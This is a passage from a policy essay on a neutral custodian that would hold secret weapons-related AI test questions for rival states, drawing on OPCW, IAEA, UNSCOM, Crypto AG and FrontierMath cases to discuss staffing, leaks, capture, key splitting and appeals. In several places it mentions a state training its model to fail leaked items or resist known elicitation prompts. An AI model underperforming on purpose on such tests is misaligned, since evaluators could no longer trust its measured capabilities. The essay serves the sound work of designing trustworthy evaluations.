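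The restriction does not cover all nuclear work. Inspectors from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands did much of the work on Iraq's uranium centrifuges, though Germany and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons of their own. The inspectors knew the technology because their three countries jointly own the enrichment company Urenco. A custodian could let a Dutch engineer mark some questions about enrichment and reserve only those about weapon design for nationals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

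Chalmers (2015), in *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, calls information "proliferative" if passing it to a non-nuclear state would break Article I or II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and "sensitive" if passing it to an unauthorised person would break a country's own secrecy rules. An American item on weapon design would be sensitive if shown to Chinese staff, but not proliferative, because China is one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. It could be both if shown to Brazilian or Swiss staff. The treaty therefore bars staff from neutral countries, whom the rivals might otherwise trust most, from seeing these items.

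A machine can sometimes check secret material so that inspectors don't have to see it. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on ways for the agency to check material from dismantled weapons without learning its secret shape or mass. They tested "information barriers", devices that take a measurement and display only a pass or a fail. Kelley writes that Russia and the United States might have accepted the remaining loopholes between themselves, but they judged the risk of leaks to inspectors from non-nuclear states too high. The three parties declared the project a success but never used the methods. An AI that marks tests inside an enclave would work similarly, but it couldn't completely replace cleared staff.

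### Biology and chemistry have no such divide

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention forbid all their members to have chemical or biological weapons, and no recognised group of states has citizens who may know more about them than others. Both treaties forbid members to help others make these weapons but allow defensive research, so knowledge of them is as lawful in a Swiss or Indian defence laboratory as in an American or Chinese one.

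This makes recruitment easier, since a custodian could let a Swiss chemist read an item without the problem that Article I creates. But the custodian also could not keep people out by telling their government that its citizens were legally ineligible, so it would have to judge each candidate.

One possible rule is to assign people to subjects they already know. A virologist who has spent ten years on a particular virus would learn which questions A considers important, but little new science. A bright generalist might learn a good deal from the marking guide. This rule would limit the number of people who gain such knowledge without excluding any nationality.

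Biologists would be harder to find than chemists. The OPCW has trained inspectors since the 1990s, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out. With no standing international inspectorate for biological weapons to recruit from, a custodian would have to hire most of its biologists from national programmes, universities or companies.

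### Three staffing plans

| | Who could understand the items | Whom the staff would answer to | What leavers would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| International civil service | Experts from many states, except on weapon design | The custodian, by oath | Knowledge of items, to many countries |
| Paired teams from the rival states | The strongest experts on weapons and AI | Their own governments, openly | Knowledge of items, straight to a rival |
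| Nationals of third states only | Many chemists, fewer AI testers, no neutral weapon designers | The custodian, though home states may favour one side | Knowledge that their own states may lack |

**An international civil service** would follow the OPCW's model. Its main weakness is that nobody can check whether staff will keep their oath. In 1995 the head of Iraq's weapons programme, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan, and UN inspectors brought a contract interpreter to question him. According to Kelley, Kamel told them to remove the interpreter because "He works for me!" The UN has few ways to vet its employees, and a custodian would mostly have to rely on background checks by candidates' home governments. Those checks would give other states no reason to trust a candidate, since they would show only that the home government did.

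If a custodian had 40 employees and each had a 2% chance of secretly working for a state, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The 2% is a guess, but a custodian of this size should assume that it has employed a spy.

**Paired teams** avoid this pretence because everyone knows whom they work for. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia used their own inspectors to check each other's nuclear forces. An American agency trained the inspectors who went to Russia and escorted the Russians who came to America. This worked because inspectors looked at things the other side had agreed to show them. In an AI test, though, a Chinese marker who read an American test item would make it useless for testing Chinese models.

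Paired teams would also stop work when relations broke down. Russia ended inspections on its territory in August 2022 and suspended the New START treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Paired teams would leave nobody in charge during such a crisis, whereas a custodian with its own staff could at least keep its items in order.

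**Nationals of third states** would be easier for both rivals to accept. Chemists should not be hard to find, since 25 of the 29 laboratories on the OPCW's list are in 22 countries other than the United States and China. But many of those countries are American allies, and nationality is a poor guide to loyalty. A Canadian who had spent ten years at an American AI company might worry China more than an American who had always worked at a university. Skilled AI testers are also scarcer outside the two countries, so a low score would be less reassuring.

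Under this plan, only nationals of Britain, France and Russia could work on weapon design questions. None of the three countries is neutral between the United States and China. A British or French expert could work with a Russian one, but American law would probably bar the Russian from seeing American test questions, so the two would have to write their own. It would be simpler for the custodian to start without questions on weapon design.

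A mixture seems more workable than any one plan. The custodian's own international staff would read, run and mark the biology and chemistry items. If the rivals were the United States and China, none of these staff would be American or Chinese. The rivals would supply people for jobs that don't require reading an item, such as guarding the door, inspecting the code and watching the drives' destruction. Each rival could also lend experts to write questions, because the custodian already leaves a rival's contributions out of tests on that rival's models.

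### Rules for when somebody leaks

The OPCW specifies in writing how much confidential information the holder of each post needs. It must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see information about that state. A custodian could apply both rules to its item bank and divide the bank so that no one person needs to know much of it.

A leaker who knew the entire bank of 3,000 items could ruin the test, so the custodian could split the bank into ten sections of 300, with different staff for each. A test of 150 items would draw 15 from every section. If someone gave B a whole section, B could train its model to fail the 15 items drawn from it. A model that would otherwise have got half of them right would lose seven or eight marks, or about five percentage points.

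Split access requires many staff. With two markers for each section, one test would need 20 markers, which is everyone left in the example where A and B each refused ten people. Using only five sections would halve the number of markers, but one leaked section could then move the score by ten points. States that want the right to refuse many staff would therefore have to accept either a larger custodian or weaker protection against leaks.

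The testers who put questions to the model don't need to see the marking guides. The markers need the guides but not the model's name. The people who wrote the questions should do neither job, because they could recognise their own and tell a government which ones had come up.

Item writers don't have to be permanent staff. Forty outside experts could supply the estimated 2,000 drafts a year by writing 50 each. With half the drafts rejected, each expert would contribute about 25 new items a year, less than 1% of the bank. The custodian wouldn't have to tell them which drafts it kept.

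Two people should always work together to open a test item or change a mark, preferably from different countries and different former employers, so that one government or company could not easily have recruited both. This makes it hard to copy a file or alter a score unnoticed. Either person could still memorise a few items a day and write them down at home, and splitting the item bank is the better defence against that.

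The custodian would also need to control where staff work next, because they would remember test items after leaving. If it retires a third of its items each year, the share of today's items still in use after t years is (2/3)ᵗ, which is 67% after one year, 30% after three and 13% after five. Someone who joined an AI company in B a month after leaving could therefore do a great deal of damage, but after five years they would know few items still in use.

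Few AI specialists would agree to stay out of their field for five years. It would be more practical to move people off secret test items for their last year, when they could train their successors on public items. The custodian would then pay them not to work for AI developers or government testing teams for two years after they left. By the end of those three years, about 70% of the secret items they had known would be out of use. With six people leaving each year, the custodian would be paying about 12 former employees at any time, in addition to its staff of 40.

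Experts on loan don't fit this arrangement, because their employers want them back. Kelley, for example, was deputy leader of the Iraq team in the early 1990s, and by 1995 was managing nuclear intelligence work at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory. A government is unlikely to lend a good scientist if he then has to stay away from his old laboratory for two years. Lent experts should therefore write questions, train staff and check retired items, and the custodian should not give them access to the live bank.

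## How could the custodian be captured, infiltrated or discredited?

Hiring rules deal with individual employees, so they would not stop a government that pays much of the custodian's budget from forcing out its director, or a foreign minister from publicly misrepresenting a secret result. Capture means that one state, company or funder gains hidden or undue influence over a supposedly neutral body. Something similar has happened to several organisations that resemble a custodian, and each case points to a missing safeguard.

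### Removing the director

In May 2000, the OPCW's member states reappointed José Bustani of Brazil as Director-General for a second term ending in May 2005. The United States supported him then, but by January 2002 it wanted him out. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) sets out the American case. The United States blamed Bustani for a financial crisis that had cut inspections to 55% of the planned number, and it objected to his offering OPCW inspectors for work in Iraq. A US official called his attempt to remove his Australian deputy the last straw. Bustani replied that the United States had imposed a budget too small for the work.

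In March, the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all the Council's members. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). Russia, China, Iran and Brazil were among the seven against. Dismissal there required only two-thirds of the members present and voting, so the abstentions did not count. Under the Council's rule, the motion would have needed votes from 97 of the OPCW's 145 members, about twice as many as it got.

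Money may have swayed some of those votes. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. But others also had complaints about him. The British government told Parliament that he had lost the confidence of many Council members, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges found that the states had convened the session correctly but called their reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". The judges did not decide whether he had managed the OPCW badly. They held that states could end such an official's term early only for grave misconduct, if at all, and only after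 a fair hearing before an independent body. They set the dismissal aside and awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 for moral injury. He had not asked for his job back, which his successor had already held for almost a year.

A custodian's founding agreement could adopt the tribunal's conditions and also require the votes of two-thirds of all members to dismiss the head, who would stay in post until the independent body had ruled. If A and B were the only members, neither could dismiss the head alone, but they could still do so together.

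A reserve can protect the custodian's budget when a state stops paying. If the reserve equals one year's spending and the state paid 22% of the budget, the reserve covers the gap for about four and a half years (1 ÷ 0.22). If A and B each pay half and one of them stops, it lasts only two years, so a custodian for two rivals would need either a larger reserve or more contributors. A state that falls behind on its payments should lose the right to request tests but remain subject to them, because otherwise it could avoid a bad result by not paying.

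### Equipment on loan

UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, depended on governments for much of its technology. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that inspectors had carried radio equipment that captured the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation and hoped it would show how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The US government confirmed that the operation had taken place.

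Two months later, Gellman (1999) reported a second operation, which UNSCOM had not authorised. The commission was monitoring more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in March 1996 it began sending camera images to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them. The antennas picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which were valuable to American war planners but had little to do with UNSCOM's work.

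The evidence for the second operation is weaker, because the sources were anonymous. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM, did not believe the story. He pointed out that Iraqi technicians were always dismantling the relays and should have found any antennas. A White House spokesman maintained that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

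If Gellman's sources were right, UNSCOM had some warning. Its director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer, who told UNSCOM very little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. Some technical staff noticed unexplained radio bursts but could not find the source. UNSCOM had no engineers of its own who could take apart an American-built relay and say what every component was for.

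Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN review panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, not experts on loan from governments. A custodian would also need a rule about equipment. The most tempting offer would probably be elicitation software, which finds the wording that gets an answer out of a model. A company in A might have a much better program than any the custodian owns, but the program could also store every item it handled. The custodian should refuse any tool that B's engineers can't inspect, and its own staff should do the maintenance. It would sometimes have to test with inferior tools as a result, which would make a low score less reassuring.

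### A hired car in The Hague

On 13 April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had a hired car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with an antenna under a jacket in the boot. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, they meant to break into the OPCW's wifi network and intercept its users' log-in data. Dutch military intelligence, with help from a foreign partner service, had noticed the men two days earlier. It stopped the operation that afternoon and escorted them out of the country.

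The men had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one of their laptops showed searches about Spiez Laboratory, which analyses samples for the OPCW. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the two matters were connected, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. Russia dismissed the accusations.

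The Dutch ministry credits its intelligence service and its partners, and does not mention any role for the OPCW's own security. A custodian could not count on such help against every intruder. The Netherlands belongs to NATO and might have been slower to notice or expel four officers from an allied service.

The custodian can keep items offline and split the key that decrypts them, so that a stolen password can't open them. SecureDNA splits the key for its list of hazards in this way. Suppose A, B, the custodian and two other states each hold one share of the key. Each has a 10% chance of losing its share to spies over some period, and a 10% chance of refusing to cooperate when the custodian needs to open the bank.

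| Shares needed to open the bank | Chance that spies get enough | Chance that refusals block access |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four of five key shares seems sensible, because neither rival could then stop the tests alone. But the percentages hold only if the holders fail independently, and allies might well refuse together or lose their shares to the same spy. Splitting keys also protects only stored items. The log-in data that the GRU wanted might have given it access to emails, calendars and personnel files. A foreign service could use similar files at a custodian to work out which employees to approach.

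### A Swiss company with foreign owners

Crypto AG made encryption machines in Switzerland and sold them to foreign governments. American and German intelligence services secretly owned the company together from 1970 until the Germans withdrew in 1993. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel), found that the company had exported "weak" machines whose encryption an intelligence service could realistically break.

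Switzerland's foreign intelligence service found out about the practice in the autumn of 1993. It let it continue and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the encryption too, which it later did with American consent. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned it, although another part of the government already knew. Ministers learned of the affair only in 2019, according to Swissinfo.

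The delegation concluded that Swiss law allowed this cooperation and still lets the Swiss intelligence service use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to gather information about other countries. A custodian in Switzerland would therefore want its agreement with the government to rule this out explicitly. Even then, A and B would have to trust the Swiss service, which kept its ministers uninformed for 26 years.

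Background checks on suppliers might not have helped Crypto AG's customers, since police with legal powers failed to identify the company's owners. Technical checks might have helped, because the delegation believes the company never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the equipment and even influence its design. A and B would need the same opportunity, which is the main reason to publish a custodian's methods.

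The custodian can publish its encryption method, its procedure for drawing test items and its scoring formula, because none of these depends on secrecy. Like the items, the elicitation prompts would have to stay secret, because B could train its model to resist prompts it had seen. Engineers from both states could still inspect the software that delivers the prompts.

Foreign governments said very little when the Crypto story came out. Swissinfo suggests that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. A state that discovered a custodian had been compromised might also keep quiet while others went on using it. The founding agreement should oblige both states to report such a discovery, though this duty would be hard to enforce.

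### A hole in the laboratory wall

A host state can also tamper with the work directly. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated Russian sport for the World Anti-Doping Agency, concluded in 2016 that Russia's security service had learned to open the supposedly tamper-proof sample bottles used at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. At night, people inside the drug-testing laboratory passed bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area, where others replaced the urine with clean urine collected earlier. The scheme became public after the laboratory's director left Russia and described it to journalists. Russia has denied that the state ran it.

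Each athlete's sample was split between two bottles so that a second analysis could check the first, but both bottles were in the same building. A parallel laboratory protects against a dishonest host only if its portion of the sample leaves the country before the host can alter it.

A host could swap transcripts in this way more easily than any other part of an AI test, but a custodian can make the swap detectable. As soon as the model finishes a transcript, the enclave can seal it with a hash and a random number, as A seals its items, and sign the hash. A and B take home copies of the signed hashes, so a replaced transcript would no longer match. This is much cheaper than a second laboratory, but it doesn't reveal whether somebody has read the transcripts. To prevent anyone from reading them, guards from both states would have to stay overnight and check the adjoining rooms.

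### A funder who can read the questions

OpenAI's ownership of most FrontierMath problems raised a concern about who should see a test's questions, and the way OpenAI's involvement became public raises another. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which had done well on the test. Epoch then named OpenAI as its funder but did not yet explain how much of the test the company could see.

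Most contributors to the FrontierMath benchmark, which OpenAI funded, had believed that only Epoch would use their problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but Epoch acknowledged in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the promise was verbal. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. According to The Decoder, he added that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a reserved set of problems that was still in preparation.

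Epoch withheld the solutions to that reserved set from OpenAI and promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they started work. It now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and directs readers to a conflict-of-interest statement (Epoch AI).

These changes would not be enough for weapons-related questions. OpenAI still receives the wording of the 50 reserved problems. That risk may be tolerable in mathematics because the solutions are so hard to find. If B received only the wording of A's biology questions, its own biologists could write the answers and its companies could train on them. A custodian should therefore give a funder neither questions nor answers, put all contributions into a common fund, and publish its funding contracts before anyone writes an item.

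There is no sign that the funding corrupted Epoch's measurements, and Epoch's score for o3-mini was far below the one OpenAI had announced. The secrecy did more harm than the funding, because outsiders could not tell at first whether to trust a score that may have been measured honestly.

### The argument over BZ

After the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW sent samples to four designated laboratories (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2018). The OPCW gave Britain its report on 12 April 2018, the day before the Dutch stopped the GRU's operation. On 14 April, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said he had confidential information from Spiez Laboratory. He cited a laboratory report dated 27 March, according to RFE/RL.

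Lavrov claimed that the samples contained the chemical warfare agent BZ and a precursor used to make it. He said that NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals, but that Russia and the Soviet Union had never developed it (PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*). If the claim were true, it would suggest that Russia was not responsible.

The OPCW answered on 18 April that the precursor, known as 3Q, had been in a control sample that its own laboratory had prepared. In remarks that even TASS carried, Marc-Michael Blum, the laboratory's head, said, "Otherwise it has nothing to do with the samples collected by the OPCW Team."

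This explanation fits the OPCW's normal practice. Lavrov's claim could also contain a true detail, if somebody had seen a real report and presented the control sample as evidence. But outsiders could not check this. A Spiez spokesman said that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, and that the OPCW had refused a Russian request to name the laboratories, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). Only the OPCW could settle the question, and Lavrov had just accused it of hiding evidence.

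The OPCW could have shortened the argument by publishing, before it sent out the samples, a hash of a file listing what was in each control. After Lavrov spoke, it could have released the file without naming a laboratory, and anyone could have confirmed that the OPCW had written "3Q" before the laboratories started work. The file would not have proved that the bottle matched the list, but testing a spare portion of the control could have settled that.

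A custodian should do the same with its control transcripts. Otherwise B could leak one and say that the custodian had invented evidence against its model. Using more than one team of markers would also help. Lavrov's claim concerned one laboratory's report, and a critic would also have had to explain the other three to overturn the whole finding.

### An appeal that opens a few answers

A sealed record can prove what was in a control, but it can't resolve a disagreement about whether a marker judged an answer fairly. For that, somebody outside the custodian has to read the answer. Suppose B's model gets 84 of 150 items right, or 56%, and the agreed warning level is 50%. B believes that the markers were too generous but can't say which marks are wrong. An appeal could work like this:

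1. B has 60 days to appeal. It states what it thinks went wrong but need not identify any items.

2. Five experts from third countries form the panel. A and B each choose one from a list that both approved years earlier, and a draw decides the other three. None of them has worked on the test.

3. The panel goes to the test site and checks the transcripts against the signed hashes. It then draws 30 of the 84 answers that the markers counted as right and marks them again.

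4. If it finds two or more wrong marks, it re-marks all 84. Otherwise the result stands.

5. The panel publishes the number of marks it changed and any dissenting opinion, but no items.

For B to bring the score below 50%, at least ten of the 84 marks would have to be wrong. If exactly ten are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 93% chance of containing at least two of them. The panel would therefore usually detect an error large enough to change the verdict, and would usually need to read only 30 answers.

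The appeal uses up 30 items, because five more people have now read them. That is 1% of a bank of 3,000, which is acceptable once, but if B appealed after each of 20 tests, it would use up at least a fifth of the bank. A limit of perhaps one unsuccessful appeal a year would discourage B from appealing only to exhaust the items.

State A might also appeal, arguing that the testers had not tried hard enough to draw out the knowledge in B's model. Re-marking would not help, so the panel would need to run the model again. B could take its weights home after the first test and bring them back for the appeal, and the recorded hash would show whether the file was the same. The founding agreement would have to require B to bring them back, since B would not want to repeat a test it had passed.

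An appeal may not persuade the state that loses it. It would be more useful for persuading governments that have not taken a side, like the 43 that abstained in the vote on Bustani. They will not read the test items either, but they could see that people approved in advance by both rivals had read some of them.

### How lasting was the damage?

Several of these bodies continued to do useful work. The OPCW's member states eased its financial problems at a conference in October 2002, six months after removing Bustani, and large-scale destruction of chemical weapons was under way in all four states that had declared them (SIPRI). In 2021, members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, over the opposition of Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. But governments cast those votes, so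 the result is poor evidence of whether the OPCW's staff could resist pressure from a major contributor.

UNSCOM's findings outlasted the organisation. The Arms Control Association wrote in 1999 that the spying reports may have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and UNMOVIC replaced it that year. Yet the UN's review panel judged that the inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly assessing their own organisations' work, but the panel's judgement was later supported when American search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

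A custodian may recover after its director loses a political fight or a foreign minister attacks its results, but theft may be harder to recover from. The OPCW can have a soil sample analysed again even after a spy has read the laboratory's report, because the chemicals in it are the same. A stolen test item can't be used again on the thief's models, however honest the custodian's staff are. Theft may also go unnoticed, as Crypto AG's customers failed to notice for decades that their cipher machines were weak.

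A custodian could look for signs of theft by keeping a second bank of test items at another site, with different staff and key holders. Once a year, it could test B's model on 150 items from each bank. If the two sets are equally hard for the reference models, the model's two scores would seldom differ by more than about 12 percentage points by chance. A larger gap would suggest that B had trained its model on the bank where it scored higher. The custodian could then switch to the other bank while it looked for the leak.

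## Which bodies could take the role, and what could states do without one?

A custodian would need the consent of the states it served, whatever its safeguards. The United States and China matter most because they build the strongest models. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that President Trump suggested in November 2026 that no third country came close. No existing body combines a suitable mandate, the right experts, secure rooms and the trust of both governments.

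| Body | Work today | Expertise | Secure facilities | Standing with Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Oversees the ban on chemical weapons | Weapons chemistry, little AI testing | Its own laboratory | Both are members |
| IAEA | Checks how states use nuclear material | Nuclear measurement, very few weapon designers | Its own laboratories | Both are members |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Tests AI models for one government | AI testing | Those of one government | Shares a network with Washington but not Beijing |
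| A Swiss institution | Nothing of this kind yet | Weapons chemistry at Spiez | Spiez Laboratory | Switzerland has joined neither side's AI grouping |
| International network of AI institutes | Compares tools and methods | The strongest in AI testing | Those of its members | Beijing is outside |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Spreads AI skills and technology | Still setting up | Still setting up | Washington is outside |
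| AVERI, MLCommons and IBBIS | Audits, benchmarks and DNA screening | AI testing or biosecurity | No immunity from their host states | No formal standing with either |

### The treaty organisations

The OPCW comes closest to fitting the role. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all belong to it, and it already has inspectors, secrecy rules and a laboratory. Its treaty covers toxins such as ricin as well as manufactured chemicals, so it could plausibly hold test questions about both. The treaty does not cover viruses and bacteria, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that could hold those questions instead. This is a large gap because most of the tests described so far concern biology.

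*Beyond the Binary* suggests a limited role, helping to develop common tests. Even that would require member states to agree that testing AI models serves the treaty, and then to pay for adding AI specialists to a staff of chemists.

The IAEA could keep a sealed set of nuclear questions without opening it, as it briefly did with Libya's nuclear weapon drawings, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty would bar most of its inspectors from marking answers about weapon design. Both organisations might be more useful as holders of one share of the key that opens the question bank. A key holder doesn't need to know about AI and never sees the questions, so their members would have less to object to.

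### Singapore, Switzerland and the network

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has more practical experience because it ran its own private prompts on a Google model in the 2026 pilot. However, it answers to one government and belongs to the international network, which includes the United States but not China.

Singapore also depends on American hardware. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres abroad, and it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Singaporean test site might therefore need a US licence to buy its machines, which would let Washington delay a test.

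Switzerland belongs to neither the network nor the Shanghai organisation. It has the chemists at Spiez, the SecureDNA Foundation and, in Geneva, IBBIS, a non-profit that promotes the screening of DNA orders. The Crypto AG affair is the obvious argument against choosing Switzerland, and Beijing would probably raise it. Switzerland still seems the easier of the two hosts for both sides to accept, provided its government committed in writing to rule out a repeat of the affair.

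The network has the best AI testers, but it is only a forum. Its members would have to make it an organisation before it could own a safe or employ someone to mark the tests. China is not a member, so it would also be handing its models to a group that includes its main rival.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* later reported that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa have joined. No G7 or EU country signed at the start, according to The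 Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists WAICO's 37 members and three priorities. WAICO is to build AI skills in developing countries, match suppliers of AI technology with countries that need it, and support the UN's work. The priorities do not include testing models for weapons knowledge. Of the countries on SESEC's list, only Kenya also belongs to the international network.

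WAICO's founding agreement lets its Council create subsidiary bodies and working groups and admit any non-member state as an observer. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO could therefore open a testing office without a new treaty and invite the United States to observe. But China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters in Shanghai and is to manage its work for now, so the United States would regard weapons questions stored there as already in China's possession.

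China and the United States are both recruiting members for their own AI groupings. China has invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which relays a Brussels news site. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, three of the five countries in the new chip rule, are WAICO members, although the rule's stated target is Chinese customers. Each new member of a grouping gives the other side a reason to refuse that member as a host, although membership doesn't prove that it would cheat for the grouping's leader.

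### Non-profits

Non-profits such as AVERI and MLCommons, which both contributed to the 2026 pilot, can start work in months without parliamentary ratification. But they lack the immunity that international organisations normally have for their premises and papers, so a court in a non-profit's home country could order it to hand over its test questions. AVERI and MLCommons are both American, so China probably wouldn't accept them as holders of secret test items. They could still supply software and methods that both sides inspect.

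### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. It took place within a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account).

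*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The quoted passages do not define what counts as an incident. An alarmingly strong result on a weapons-related test might count, or each government might treat its own model's result as a private matter.

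US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to discussing a custodian. On 10 November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Exchanging these methods would not require either side to show the other a model or a test question.

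Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump said afterwards that they favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. By late November, neither government seems to have announced the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected.

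In its readout of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" the day after it. A fourth meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments also differ on the form of cooperation. WAICO's founding agreement says that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Trump has told reporters that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA also quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". A UN custodian would suit Beijing's stated position better than Washington's. So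 far the two governments have agreed only to direct talks, so a small body they jointly create looks more likely than a new world agency.

### Who has actually proposed a custodian?

People who want international checks on AI usually start from the example of nuclear or chemical inspection. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty prohibited the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. This is encouraging for a custodian because the inspectors needed to know only which missile they were looking at.

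Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, admit that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Trained experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, but methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet produce evidence that all specialists would accept. They also repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison see between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and needs less visible infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and recommend the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits.

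That argument supports learning to verify, but it falls short of supporting a custodian. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre for checking computations. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would restrict AI development as a whole, so weapons-related tests would be a small part of what it covers. The closest published idea is the neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues suggest for companies and their auditors. The idea of a body that holds weapons questions for rival states is mostly an inference from these proposals and older cases of custody.

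### Lewis's objection

James Lewis (2026) calls demands for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. He wrote it after researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria.

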